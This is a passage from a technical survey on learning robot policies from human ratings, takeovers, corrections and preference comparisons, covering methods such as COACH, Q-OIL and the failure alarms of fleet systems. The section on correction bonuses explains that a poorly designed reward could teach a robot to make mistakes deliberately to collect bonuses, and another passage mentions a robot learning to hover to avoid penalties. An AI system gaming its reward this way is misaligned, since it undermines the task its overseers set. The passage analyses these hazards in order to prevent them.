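MacGlashan and colleagues propose that a rating approximates the action's advantage, $Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$, where $\pi$ is the robot's current policy. The first version of their paper illustrates this with a state that offers three actions. Suppose these are worth 0, 5 and 10, and the robot behaves well afterwards whichever it picks.

| What the robot usually does here | Value of usual behaviour | Rating of worst action | Rating of middle action | Rating of best action |
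|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly always the worst action | 0 | 0 | +5 | +10 |
| Nearly always the best action | 10 | −10 | −5 | 0 |
| The best action 90% of the time, otherwise the worst | 9 | −9 | −4 | +1 |

The middle action gets a score of about +5 when the robot usually does worse and about −5 when it usually does better. Praise for the best action decreases as the robot adopts it. Professional animal trainers learn to give feedback in much the same way, and teachers do something similar when they congratulate a weak student on a B but ask a strong student what went wrong.

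The dog experiment fits this formula only loosely. A dog that had taken the alright route twice and then took it again was doing what it usually did, so its step had an advantage of about zero, but it received the lowest mean rating of the three. Under the formula, the formerly good dog should have received the harshest ratings. Participants may have rated the alright dog lowest because they had already marked the detour down in both earlier episodes and were annoyed that the dog had ignored them. The experiment is good evidence that ratings depend on earlier behaviour, but the claim that they equal the advantage is a modelling assumption, chosen partly because it leads to a convenient learning rule.

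### Old ratings that contradict new ones

A single model fitted to stored policy-dependent ratings can recommend the wrong action. Suppose an engineer has ten ratings of the middle action from the table. Eight are +5, from early in training, when the robot nearly always picked the worst action, and two are -4, from late in training, when it picked the best one 90% of the time. Their average is $(8 \times 5 - 2 \times 4)/10 = 3.2$. The robot rarely tried the best action early on, so that action has one rating of +10 and nineteen of +1, which average 1.45. A model that minimises squared error predicts these averages and therefore recommends the middle action, although the trainer preferred the best one throughout.

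MacGlashan and colleagues produced a related failure on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. Using TAMER, they gave it many rewards in quick succession to teach it to stay still when it saw a pink ball. They then taught it to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it once, it drove forward. The single reward was smaller than the model had predicted, so the update lowered the predicted rating for staying still below the one for driving forward.

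Similar contradictions could arise with takeovers. A supervisor might tolerate the middle action when the robot usually does worse, but take over for the same action once the robot usually does better. RLIF would then record a reward of 0 for that action at first and −1 later. The dog experiment doesn't show that this happens, because participants could rate the dog but not steer it. MILE allows for it, since its prediction of a takeover depends on what the supervisor expects the robot to do.

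*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) points out that, at any given stage, the action with the greatest advantage is still the best choice. TAMER should therefore choose well if its predictions keep up with the changing ratings. They can do so only while the trainer is present to supply new ratings, and keeping up can be difficult even then. In a simulated grid world where ratings equalled the advantage, MacGlashan and colleagues found that 29% of TAMER's training runs never improved in 100 episodes.

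### Using each rating to adjust the current policy

MacGlashan and colleagues' remedy is COACH, short for "Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans". It doesn't predict ratings. When the trainer gives a rating $f$ to action $a$ in state $s$, COACH changes the policy's weights $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step and the gradient points in the direction that makes the action more likely. A positive rating makes the action more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and silence leaves the policy alone. A small reward can't cause the TurtleBot's mistake, because any positive rating for staying still strengthens that behaviour.

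Reinforcement learning already has algorithms that use this rule with a computed estimate of the advantage in place of $f$. Their theory shows that the policy converges to a local optimum, meaning one that no small change would improve. It also shows that the trainer needn't judge the robot's usual behaviour accurately. If they are too strict by some amount $b(s)$ that is the same for every action in a state, the average effect on the update is proportional to

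$$b(s) \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = 0,$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1. A uniformly strict trainer makes learning noisier but doesn't change where it leads.

In the simulated grid world, COACH learned fastest when the ratings equalled the advantage. When the ratings followed a fixed scheme that rewarded correct actions regardless of the current policy, both methods did well and TAMER was slightly better. Each method therefore did best with the ratings it assumes, so the simulation can't show which one suits people.

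On the TurtleBot, COACH learned five behaviours in less than two minutes each, while TAMER learned three of them. One of the five was going back and forth between the ball and the cylinder, which the trainer taught in parts. TAMER forgot some of what it had learned about the ball while it learned about the cylinder. But the trainer was one of the paper's authors and deliberately gave the kind of feedback COACH is designed for.

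### What COACH gives up

COACH avoids contradictions between old and new ratings by using each rating only once, to update the policy the trainer was watching. It therefore builds no model of the trainer's judgement. Learning stops when the trainer leaves, and a supervisor has no scores for identifying which robot most needs help.

Deep COACH relaxes this restriction. Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, use a neural network as the policy and store rated stretches of behaviour so that training can reuse them. A character in the video game Minecraft learned tasks from screen images with 10 to 15 minutes of human feedback. To allow for changes in the policy since a rating, training multiplies each stored action's contribution by

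$$\frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{then}}(a \mid s)},$$

so actions that the robot now takes more often count for more.

In theory, old ratings can still be useful, even though the reweighting corrects only how often each action appears and leaves the ratings themselves unchanged. In the example with three actions, every early rating is 10 points higher than the corresponding rating for a robot that nearly always picks the best action. Because this difference is the same for all actions, it cancels on average after the reweighting, just as strictness does.

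Deep COACH departs from that theory in two ways. It records ratings only as −1, 0 or +1, so early ratings of +5 and +10 both become +1, and the middle action and the best one get the same rating. It also always takes the most probable action, although the correction requires actions drawn at random from the policy. Arumugam and colleagues accept this because a trainer finds it hard to judge a character that keeps mixing behaviours.

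Shah and colleagues found that COACH can also fail because it ignores the discount factor $\gamma$. Suppose going left earns 4 now and 10 at the next step, while going right earns 10 now and nothing later. Going left is better only if $4 + 10\gamma > 10$, or $\gamma > 0.6$. If the trainer's ratings equal the immediate reward, COACH can choose left even when right is better. It can also go wrong if the ratings only mark actions as correct or incorrect. Their variant, E-COACH, restores the discount factor, and they prove that it converges for both kinds of rating and for ratings that equal the advantage. The proofs assume that the trainer applies one scheme consistently.

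The survey by Zhang and colleagues describes some trainers who mainly reward correct actions and ignore mistakes, others who mainly punish, and others who hardly respond. In one experiment it covers, changing the instructions changed what trainers meant by silence. COACH leaves the policy unchanged when the trainer is silent, so it loses information if a trainer who mostly punishes is silent because they approve.

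### Do side-by-side comparisons avoid the problem?

If a trainer compares two actions in the same state, the robot's usual behaviour should drop out:

$$\big[Q^{\pi}(s,a_1) - V^{\pi}(s)\big] - \big[Q^{\pi}(s,a_2) - V^{\pi}(s)\big] = Q^{\pi}(s,a_1) - Q^{\pi}(s,a_2).$$

In the example, the best action beats the middle one by 5 points at every stage of training. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise argues that relative judgements depend less on context because they already include some of it. It also lists dependence on the current policy as a property of human feedback.

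This argument concerns an idealised trainer and holds only if both options start from the same state. Suppose one clip shows the robot taking the middle action in a state where it usually takes the worst, and another shows it taking the best action in a state where it usually does so. A trainer who rewards improvement would prefer the first clip, because the improvement is 5 rather than 0. A trainer who judges the actions themselves would prefer the second, because the reward is 10 rather than 5. The standard model of such comparisons, described in the survey by Zhang and colleagues, adds up a fixed reward over each clip. It has no term for how the robot usually behaves, so fitting it to the choices of the trainer who rewards improvement would produce the wrong rewards.

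More recently, *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) reanalysed ratings from 50 people who had each used a continuous scale to rate a program as it learned a bowling game, a treasure hunt and a game of hide and seek. Ji and Chen plotted short clips of behaviour so that similar clips lay close together, and found that neighbouring clips often had very different ratings. They found the same thing for nearly identical clips from moments far apart in a session. The pattern was less obvious in bowling.

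Ji and Chen think that trainers first reward exploration and later expect progress towards the goal. Their plots are consistent with this but can't establish it, because lapses of attention would also give similar clips different ratings. Each clip also contains only three images, which may not show whether the program has already searched the room, and a left turn that is sensible in an unexplored room can be pointless in a searched one. Unlike the dog experiment, the study didn't vary the earlier behaviour while keeping the rated step the same.

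Their remedy assumes that a person's standard stays roughly constant for five seconds, which covers ten ratings. They turn the ten ratings in each window into 45 pairwise comparisons, count any difference smaller than 5% of the scale as a tie, and fit a Bradley-Terry model. The resulting reward model continues to train the program after the person has left. In the example with three actions, this procedure would recover the right order, since the best action outscores the middle one both early and late. Only comparisons between early and late ratings go wrong, such as an early +5 for the middle action against a late +1 for the best.

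With ratings from the 15 people who had scored highest on cognitive tests, programs trained this way did better on all three tasks than programs whose reward model predicted the ratings directly. Performance fell when Ji and Chen removed the five-second limit and compared ratings from the whole session, which supports the view that trainers' standards drift. The drop doesn't show that the program's improvement caused the drift, since a trainer who grew tired or changed their mind would also rate more consistently over five seconds than over ten minutes.

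With all 50 people, the method did slightly worse than direct prediction on the treasure hunt. Ji and Chen got better results by having the 50 fitted models vote on each pair of clips. Comparing nearby ratings can correct for slow shifts in a rater's standard, but not for careless ratings.

The comparisons in this study came from separate ratings, so nobody saw two clips side by side. A more direct test would repeat the dog experiment with pairs. Participants would first watch a bad or a good dog, then choose between two routes from the same starting cell. If their choices didn't depend on which dog they had watched, engineers would have better grounds for combining comparisons from different stages of training.

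## What predicts when people intervene

People may take over when the robot is about to do something clearly worse than what they would do themselves. They may instead react to a stretch of poor behaviour, in which case the robot's next action should matter less than what it has done over the last few moments. Teegavarapu and colleagues collected records of real takeovers to help separate these possibilities.

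### Eight people and 24 training runs

Eight people who were already familiar with steering robots remotely each supervised a simulated arm as it learned three pick-and-place and assembly tasks by reinforcement learning. They watched two camera views and could take over at any time with a 3D mouse. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 recorded steps, and a human was in control for about 40,000 of them.

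The researchers also trained a separate reference policy for each task until it performed well, and used its value functions, $V^*$ and $Q^*$, to judge the robot's behaviour at each step. When the only reward comes at the end of the task, the value of a state is roughly $\gamma^n$, where $n$ is the number of steps the reference policy would need to finish, so a high value means that the robot is nearly done.

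The researchers first compared single actions, dividing the value of the robot's action at each step by the value of the reference policy's action. This ratio was nearly the same just before takeovers as at other times. They then measured progress, $V^*(s_t) - V^*(s_{t-k})$, the change in value over the last $k$ steps. Progress was lower before takeovers than at other times for every participant and every task. In the example runs, the value climbs, then levels off or drops before the person takes over.

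Action quality may have separated the moments so poorly because a single bad action reduces the value very little. With a discount factor of 0.99, an action that wastes two steps has a ratio of 0.98, and ordinary errors in a learned value function could hide such a small difference. Nine such actions in a row waste 18 steps and reduce the value by about 17%, which is much easier to detect. The result is evidence against the idea that people react to a single bad action, but they may still compare where the robot is heading with where they would take it.

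### A rule with a nine-step memory

Teegavarapu and colleagues turned the finding into a formula for the probability that a person intervenes:

$$P(\text{takeover at step } t) = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{when } \Delta_t < \delta, \\ \beta & \text{when } \Delta_t \geq \delta, \end{cases}$$

where $\Delta_t$ is the progress over the last $k$ steps and $\delta$ is a threshold. They call this the *progress-aware model*. Because it looks back $k$ steps, it is *non-Markovian*, meaning that the current state isn't enough to make the prediction. The probabilities $\alpha$ and $\beta$ allow for people who don't always react in the same way.

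To choose $k$ and $\delta$, they tried every window from 1 to 32 steps and thresholds between −0.5 and 0.5. They kept the pair with the highest F1 score, which combines *precision* (the share of predicted interventions that really happened) and *recall* (the share of real interventions that the model predicted):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

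Accuracy would have been a poor metric, since a model that never predicts a takeover would be right about 92% of the time. The best setting was $k = 9$ and $\delta = -0.158$, and these values were used for all three tasks and all eight people.

The table compares the rule with two alternatives on held-out human data. The action-quality rule predicts a takeover when the robot's action is worse than it should be, much like the rule Luo and colleagues assumed in their simulations. The random rule predicts takeovers at random, as often as people made them, which was in about 84 of every 1,000 moments. Its precision therefore equals that rate, and the last two columns follow from it.

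| Rule | Precision | Recall | F1 | Moments flagged per 1,000 | Takeovers caught, out of 84 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 0.175 | 0.606 | 0.27 | 290 | 51 |
| Action quality | 0.114 | 0.449 | 0.18 | 331 | 38 |
| Random | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.08 | 84 | 7 |

The progress rule flags fewer moments than the action-quality rule but catches more takeovers. Takeovers were nearly four times as common in the moments it flagged as in the rest. However, a supervisor who responded to every flag would mostly be checking robots that people had left alone, because more than four in five flags are followed by no takeover. The rule also misses 39% of takeovers.

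Precision was low partly because takeovers were rare. The rule raised a false alarm at about 26% of the moments without a takeover, and those moments far outnumbered the ones with a takeover. In Korkmaz and Bıyık's study testing MILE, people intervened 30% to 40% of the time. At a rate of 35%, a rule with the same recall and false alarm rate would have a precision of about 56%. We therefore can't compare the two models directly by their published scores.

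Teegavarapu and colleagues did not test MILE's formula, the main rival to the action-quality rule, on their recordings. Unlike MILE, the action-quality rule includes neither the person's mental model of the robot nor a penalty for taking over. MILE also has some memory in practice, because Korkmaz and Bıyık gave its networks the three previous states along with the current one. A fair comparison would fit both models to the same takeovers and give them the same amount of history.

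### Losing ground or standing still

The fitted threshold is −0.158, so the rule doesn't flag a robot that stands still, because its change in value is 0. If values run from 0 to 1, the robot's value has to fall considerably before the rule flags it. For example, it might drop from 0.60 to 0.44 in nine steps, which takes the robot from about 51 steps away from success to about 81.

In the plotted runs, people also took over when the value was merely flat, which may account for some of the takeovers that the rule misses. But the numbers are stronger evidence that people step in when things get worse than that they step in when nothing happens. If a robot has learned to hover to avoid penalties, these data are therefore weaker evidence that a supervisor would interrupt it than the phrase "stalled progress" suggests.

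Teegavarapu and colleagues say they tuned $k$ and $\delta$ on held-out data, and they also report scores on held-out data. If they used the same recordings for both, the scores are somewhat inflated, although fitting only two numbers to so many steps leaves little room for overfitting. They describe no similar tuning for the action-quality rule, so it may have been at a disadvantage.

The wording of the task may have helped too. According to the study's protocol, participants intervened when they judged the robot's behaviour "unsuccessful or making insufficient progress". If the instructions used similar words, the model found roughly what participants had been told to do. Someone told to prevent damage might take over because the arm was moving too fast, even if it was making good progress.

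The rule also needs a reference value function, and training one requires a policy that can already do the task. An engineer who has such a policy would have little need for an alarm. The rule is more useful for simulating supervisors, which lets researchers compare learning methods without recruiting people for every experiment.

Teegavarapu and colleagues tested whether simulated supervisors would rank learning methods in the same order as real people. Four people supervised six methods on two of the simulated tasks, for a total of 48 runs, and the researchers ranked the methods by final success. They repeated this with simulated supervisors that timed their interventions by the progress rule, by the action-quality rule or at random. Only the progress rule produced the same ranking as the real people. The action-quality rule made HG-DAgger look better than it was, and random timing did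 the same for HIL, a method that adds human actions to the training data for ordinary reinforcement learning.

This is good evidence that the choice of simulated supervisor can change which method seems best. In many of the simulated results for RLIF and MILE, the supervisors followed the same rule that the method assumed, so those rankings may not hold with people. The perfect match is based on one ordering of six methods, two of which are versions of the researchers' own. Both tasks were also among those used to fit the rule, so the match doesn't show that the same $k$ and $\delta$ would suit a new task.

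### Progress that people can see

A value function can register a loss of progress that no human would notice. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) provide an example in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*. They asked 27 people to watch a simulated tracked robot explore tunnels in four scenarios. Everyone saw the same recording until they intervened by placing a point on the map for the robot to drive to. The recording then stopped, and the researchers later simulated what the robot would have done next.

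When asked why they intervened, participants often said that the robot had stopped, was stuck against a wall or was going back over old ground. Stalls were likely to come up because the robot got stuck in three of the four scenarios. In the fourth, the robot kept moving, but near the end of its mission it chose a long tunnel that it had already explored over a short one that it hadn't. Only a few people noticed and corrected this. A robot that keeps moving can apparently waste a lot of time without prompting a takeover.

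The 11 novices also intervened earlier than the 11 people with intermediate experience and the five experienced operators, who tended to give the robot time to free itself. One intermediate participant described waiting 10 to 20 seconds because the robot sometimes sorted itself out. The statistical analysis treats each person's four interventions as if they came from different people, so the difference between groups is less certain than the reported $p$-values suggest. Still, the difference raises doubt about fitting one window and one threshold to everyone. All eight people in Teegavarapu and colleagues' study knew how to operate a robot, so a rule fitted to them may predict interventions later than novices make them.

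People's opinion of the robot can also affect when they intervene. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) report in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* that, in their earlier work, people tended to step in sooner, and sometimes needlessly, when a robot appeared more competent. The progress rule can't represent this because it would treat the same setback identically for any robot. MILE could in principle, since its mental model describes what the supervisor expects, but it would normally predict that a takeover is less likely when the robot is competent.

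Wang and colleagues model the decision to grab a moving robot arm using seven features of its motion, including its distance from the goal, how directly it is moving there, and how easily an observer could tell where it is going. Like Teegavarapu and colleagues, they assume that the decision depends on how the motion unfolds. They found that the timing and initial direction of a correction together helped a robot infer the person's goal early, but timing added little when the robot had to work out the exact requirements of the task.

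### How good are the corrections?

The same recordings show what people did once they had control. Teegavarapu and colleagues scored each human action by the number of steps to the goal after taking it, divided by the number after the reference policy's action:

$$\frac{n(s, a)}{n(s, a^*)}.$$

A perfect action scores 1. Actions from full demonstrations averaged 1.91, while actions during interventions averaged 3.16. Some of this gap probably reflects the situation rather than carelessness, because a supervisor who has just taken over an arm in an awkward position has a harder job than someone demonstrating the task from the start. Small mistakes near the end of a task also raise the score sharply. With two steps to go, an action that adds four steps scores 3.

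The researchers also measured whether each stretch of human control brought the robot closer to success:

$$\frac{1}{k}\log_{\gamma}\frac{V^*(s_t)}{V^*(s_{t+k})},$$

where $k$ is now the length of the stretch. The result is the number of steps saved per step taken. It is 1 for a person who matches the reference policy, 0 for one who gets nowhere, and negative for one who makes matters worse. In 83% of the stretches the score was below 1, and in 30% it was negative.

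Few people are likely to match a policy trained specially for the task, so the 30% is more worrying than the 83%. The 30% may be somewhat too high, however. The remaining 17% of stretches did as well as the reference policy or better, which suggests that the reference is imperfect and was measured with some error. The reference may also undervalue sensible approaches that differ from its own, such as backing away to try another grasp.

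Depending on the participant, the human's action had a higher value than the robot's in 52% to 70% of corrections. We would expect a higher figure if people intervened because their own next action was better, as in the comparison account. People may misjudge the difference, as MILE allows, or they may have a better plan whose benefit appears only after several steps. In either case, a method that treats every human action as preferable to the robot's will learn from many wrong labels.

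Copying such actions can make a robot perform worse. *When, Where, and What to Correct* (Singh, Caniot and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a real robot, starting with policies that could nearly do three precise tasks: stacking trays, putting a marker into a narrow groove and stacking cups. A person added small adjustments to the robot's own movements when needed. The policies succeeded in 12 of 36 attempts without adjustments, and in 11 of 36 with a model trained to copy the person's adjustments. On the trays, copying reduced successes from seven in 12 to three.

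The researchers' own method, ARC, used the same corrections to decide when to adjust the movement and which joints to move together. It then learned the size and direction of each adjustment by trial and error, with a reward for completing the task. It succeeded in 27 of 36 attempts. The copying model could adjust all seven joints freely, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of copying. But another copying model, which Singh and colleagues trained with ARC's restrictions, still made much larger adjustments than ARC, with a median of 0.52 degrees compared with 0.14.

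Corrections may be even worse on more complicated robots. *ROVE* assumes that takeovers of humanoid robots produce a mixture of good and bad data, and cites earlier work in which a mismatch at the moment of takeover made the robot's hand jump.

### Rewarding the correction without rewarding the mistake

Even a clumsy correction can contain a useful hint, such as which side of an object to approach. Q-OIL, the learning method that Teegavarapu and colleagues built on their findings, uses corrections as suggestions of what to try. It adds a small bonus, $b$, to the reward for every step a human controls. This makes the robot more likely to try similar actions, and the task reward then determines whether they were good.

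Giving the robot a bonus for being corrected would backfire, because it would raise the value of the mistake that led to the correction, just as RLIF's penalty lowers the value of the states that lead to it. Suppose the bonus is 0.025 per step and a takeover lasts 20 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the takeover adds about 0.45 to the value of the robot's last action before it. Completing the whole task is worth only 1, so the robot could learn to make mistakes to collect the bonuses.

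Q-OIL solves the problem with two *critics*, which are networks that estimate the value of actions. The task critic learns only from the task reward. For a step with reward $r$ that leads to state $s'$, its training target is

$$r + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(s', a'),$$

where $a'$ is the action the policy would take next. The optimistic critic's target is

$$r + b \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{human in control}] + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(s', a').$$

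The optimistic critic takes its estimate of future reward from the task critic, which is trained without bonuses. Each human step therefore gets only its own 0.025 bonus, and the step before the takeover gets none. The policy learns to choose actions that the optimistic critic rates highly. A second, weaker training term encourages it to copy the human's actions.

The 0.025 bonus offsets about two and a half steps of delay close to the goal and about five where the value is 0.5, so a correction that causes much more delay than that will still score below a better action. As the robot needs fewer corrections, steps with a bonus also make up a smaller share of the training data and have less influence.

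Teegavarapu and colleagues confirmed that the second critic matters. As they increased the bonus from 0.01 to 0.5 in simulation, success stayed stable with two critics but fell with one. In a simple grid world, the single critic spread the bonus over every state the robot had visited, and the robot got stuck instead of heading for the goal.

When four people supervised simulated robots, Q-OIL did better than all the alternatives and needed fewer interventions. On a real robot arm, one person supervised three tasks: dropping a pen into a bowl, unbuttoning a shirt and inserting a peg. Success was 10% to 50% higher than with the other methods, and human effort was almost 30% lower.

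The researchers also used Q-OIL to improve large pretrained policies on two tasks for a two-armed robot. They compared it with BC+RL, which combines behavior cloning with reinforcement learning and is identical to Q-OIL with the bonus set to zero.

| Job | Success with Q-OIL | Success with BC+RL | Human control with Q-OIL | Human control with BC+RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | 50% | 0% | 18.1% | 25.2% |
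| Pouring coffee beans from a test tube | 70% | 30% | 10.7% | 23.8% |

The bottle figures come from 30 test attempts and the coffee figures from only ten, so the bottle difference is more convincing. A simulated test of correction quality fits the explanation behind the method. With perfect corrections, most methods did well and HG-DAgger was competitive. Q-OIL's lead was largest when the weakest policies supplied the corrections.

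### Learning the warning signs from takeovers

A working fleet needs an alarm that relies on what the robots can sense, without a reference value function. One approach is to train a classifier on the moments just before people took over. ARC does this with a *gate*, a small network that determines when to adjust the robot's movement. Singh and colleagues trained it using the five states before each correction as positive examples and robot-controlled states far from any correction as negative examples.

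The training data excluded the states during corrections. A gate trained on those states never activated in ten new runs without a person, while the gate trained on the preceding states activated in all ten. Once a person has started to move the arm, the situation no longer looks like one the robot would reach by itself, so a classifier can learn to recognise that a person is helping rather than that the robot is in trouble.

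On the marker task, the gate caught 17 of the 36 corrections held out from training. Its average precision across all alarm thresholds was 0.137, nearly four times the 0.037 expected from random guessing, but it would still raise many false alarms, as with the progress rule. On the cup task, its average precision was 0.340. The gate learned from only eight to ten runs per task, so more data might help. Singh and colleagues expect the gate to vary with the operator and each new task to need its own corrections.

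Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models*, use the same kind of label on a larger scale. Their system, Sirius-Fleet, supervises robots that share one policy for many tasks. It first trains a *world model*, a network that predicts how the camera images will change over the next few moments. The world model learns from recordings of many tasks and then stays fixed. Two detectors examine its predictions:

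- A failure classifier, trained separately for each task, sorts each predicted moment into ordinary running, the lead-up to a takeover, or human control.
- A novelty detector measures how far the predicted scene is from the scenes in earlier recordings of the task, and raises an alarm if the distance is too great.

The detectors complement each other because the classifier can recognise only the kinds of trouble that have already led someone to intervene. Liu and colleagues update the classifier with the latest takeovers after each round of work. They also relax the novelty threshold for tasks on which the robot needs less help, so that a reliable robot doesn't alert people too often.

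An operator watched simulated robots continuously and took over whenever a state looked unsafe. The detectors then ran on the same recordings, to test how well their alarms matched human judgement. The table shows how much the alarms overlapped with the operator's interventions.

| Task | Novelty only | Failure classifier only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up a coffee mug | 85.1% | 87.0% | 99.4% |
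| Opening a double door | 42.8% | 63.3% | 78.4% |
| Turning off a microwave | 54.9% | 50.0% | 74.5% |
| Moving an object from counter to cabinet | 43.1% | 56.2% | 73.7% |
| Turning off a tap | 11.3% | 38.8% | 45.0% |

The same system matched nearly every intervention on the coffee task but fewer than half on the tap task. The figures seem to measure recall, the share of human interventions that the alarms covered. If so, using both detectors was almost certain to raise them, because two detectors cover more moments than one. The figures don't measure how many false alarms came with the improvement, so we can't compare them directly with the F1 scores of the progress rule.

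In one recording, the operator stepped in when the gripper wasn't aiming at the object, when the arm paused during a grasp and when it failed to bend down far enough. Only the pause is an obvious stall. A person could see the other two errors before progress stopped, which suggests that a rule based on progress would catch some of these takeovers late.

### Learning the warning signs from success

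Failures are rare once a robot works well, and some engineers prefer not to wait for them. Yu, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *ARMADA*, use a detector called FLOAT that needs only demonstrations and successful runs. It represents each camera image by the numbers that the robot's own policy computes from it. It then looks for the cheapest way to match the run so far with each demonstration, a calculation known as *optimal transport*. Its score for a run $\tau$ is the cost of the closest match:

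$$\lambda(\tau) = \min_n \sum_{i,j} \mu^{(n)}_{ij}\, c^{(n)}_{ij},$$

where $c^{(n)}_{ij}$ is how much moment $i$ of demonstration $n$ differs from moment $j$ of the run, and $\mu^{(n)}_{ij}$ is how strongly the matching pairs those moments. FLOAT raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold that nearly all successful runs stay below.

Yu and colleagues report an accuracy of nearly 95% over four real tasks, including folding a towel and hanging a mug. This is the average of the share of failed runs that set off an alarm and the share of successful runs that didn't. Accuracy can differ a good deal between tasks. In a further comparison, it was 94.5% for pouring marbles but 80.2% for hanging the mug.

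More importantly, the 95% is FLOAT's accuracy at detecting failures, not at predicting takeovers. FLOAT has to decide whether a run will miss its time limit, and an alarm late in the run still counts as correct. A supervisor may take over much earlier, or may take over a run that would have succeeded anyway. FLOAT could therefore detect failures accurately and still be poor at predicting what a particular person will do.

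FLOAT gave a false alarm when a robot took unusually long to grasp a mug but then hung it up correctly. An experienced supervisor might have waited, while a novice might well have stepped in. FLOAT also reacted late to some subtle early errors, because it could detect them only after the run had drifted from the demonstrations.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes two monitors that also work without failure data. One detects erratic behaviour by checking whether the robot's successive plans agree with each other. The other uses a general vision-language model to judge whether the task is progressing. The first monitor could miss failures in which the robot confidently does the wrong thing. In Yu and colleagues' tests, FLOAT was over 20% more accurate than the first monitor used alone. General reward models, which estimate progress on many tasks,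 can also detect failures.

### What the alarms save

Both fleet systems needed less human help over time. Sirius-Fleet required full supervision in its first round because it had no takeovers to learn from. In the next two rounds, it called a person only when a detector raised an alarm. The combined success rate of robots and people stayed above 95%, both in simulation and on real arms. The robots' success rate without help rose by 13% in simulation and 45% on the real tasks, and success relative to the amount of human intervention also improved. Only five operators took part, so it is unclear how well the detectors would work with a more varied group.

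ARMADA puts calls for help in a queue and assigns each one to a free operator. The robot then retraces its steps to an earlier point while the person restores the scene, for example by standing a fallen mug upright. Over three rounds, the share of human intervention fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for Sirius, the earlier system that a person watches constantly. But ARMADA started from a higher share because resetting the scene required extra help in the first round. In 20 minutes, it collected more than twice as much human intervention with three robots as with one.

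The alarms account for only part of these savings, because the policies in both systems also improved between rounds, and a better policy needs less help whatever triggers the requests. Yu and colleagues found that success improved much less without the retracing step, so some of the benefit came from collecting better corrections.

Alarms also change the labels that later models learn from. If people look at a robot only after an alarm, a lack of intervention at other times means that nobody was watching. When the detectors miss some kind of failure, nobody takes over, and the failure never becomes a training example for the next round's classifier. An engineer could guard against this by asking people to watch a random sample of runs from start to finish.

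Even an alarm that predicts human takeovers perfectly may not be worth answering. *RESCUE* (2026) proposes judging alarms together with the interventions they trigger. It restores the robot and its policy to a saved state, then measures whether an intervention from there leads to recovery and what finishing the task requires. In Jiang and colleagues' tunnels, the robot did not explore a significantly larger area when novices intervened than when it worked alone. An alarm that predicted those interventions exactly would have called the novices in for almost no benefit.

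## Fitting a preference model for a new task from few comparisons

An alarm trained on takeovers from one job may be of little use in the next. If every new job needs its own model of the supervisor's judgement, as with Sirius-Fleet's failure classifiers, that model has to be fitted from little human feedback.

One way to fit a preference model with little effort is to train a small network on comparisons. The supervisor watches two recordings and picks the better one, which takes no skill at steering the robot. An engineer can refit the network soon after each new choice, and the result reflects what this supervisor wants from this job. The network can also guide a much larger policy that stays fixed, as in Tang and colleagues' work on plugging in connectors. However, a small network starts with no information about the job, so it has to learn everything from the labels.

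### From one answer to a reward for every step

The person compares two *segments*, which are short recorded stretches of behaviour, often about 25 steps long. Reinforcement learning needs a reward for each step, but the person judges a segment as a whole. The usual solution is for the network to predict a reward $\hat r(s,a)$ for every step and to add the predictions up over the segment $\sigma$:

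$$\hat R(\sigma) = \sum_{t} \hat r(s_t, a_t).$$

The two totals then serve as the scores in the Bradley-Terry model, and training makes the recorded answers as probable as possible.

Suppose the network predicts an average reward of 0.10 per step for one 25-step segment and 0.06 for another. The totals are 2.5 and 1.5, so the model predicts a 73% chance that the person will prefer the first segment. If the person picks the second, training lowers the predicted reward of every step in the first segment and raises it for every step in the second. A single answer can't show which step made the difference. Over many comparisons, steps typical of preferred segments end up with higher predicted rewards, while the predictions for steps equally common in preferred and rejected segments are raised about as often as they are lowered.

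Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, point out that each answer to a comparison conveys at most one bit of information. A demonstration conveys much more, as Bıyık (2022) notes in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, because it records what the person did at every step. Learning a reward from scratch therefore takes many comparisons. PEBBLE (2021) used up to 50,000 for a single simulated task, and a computer program supplied the answers because a person would not answer that many.

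### Learning from earlier tasks first

Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, reduced the number of comparisons by training the reward model on other tasks first. Their pretraining looks for initial weights $\psi$ that need only a small adjustment to suit any of the earlier tasks. For task $i$, with comparisons $\mathcal{D}_i$ and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ described above, one training step changes the weights to

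$$\psi_i = \psi - \alpha \nabla_\psi \mathcal{L}(\psi, \mathcal{D}_i),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. Pretraining then chooses $\psi$ to minimise the total loss *after* that step, $\sum_i \mathcal{L}(\psi_i, \mathcal{D}_i)$. This technique is known as model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML. The initial weights needn't predict the answers for any task well, as long as a few comparisons are enough to correct them.

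The new task then proceeds in a loop:

1. The robot practises, and at intervals a person answers a few questions about segments of its behaviour.
2. The computer resets the reward model to $\psi$ and adapts it to all the answers so far.
3. The adapted model assigns new rewards to the steps the robot has recorded.
4. Reinforcement learning continues with those rewards.

The reset in the second step improved performance. A version that started at $\psi$ but kept adjusting the same weights generally did worse than the full method, but better than PEBBLE, which had no pretraining.

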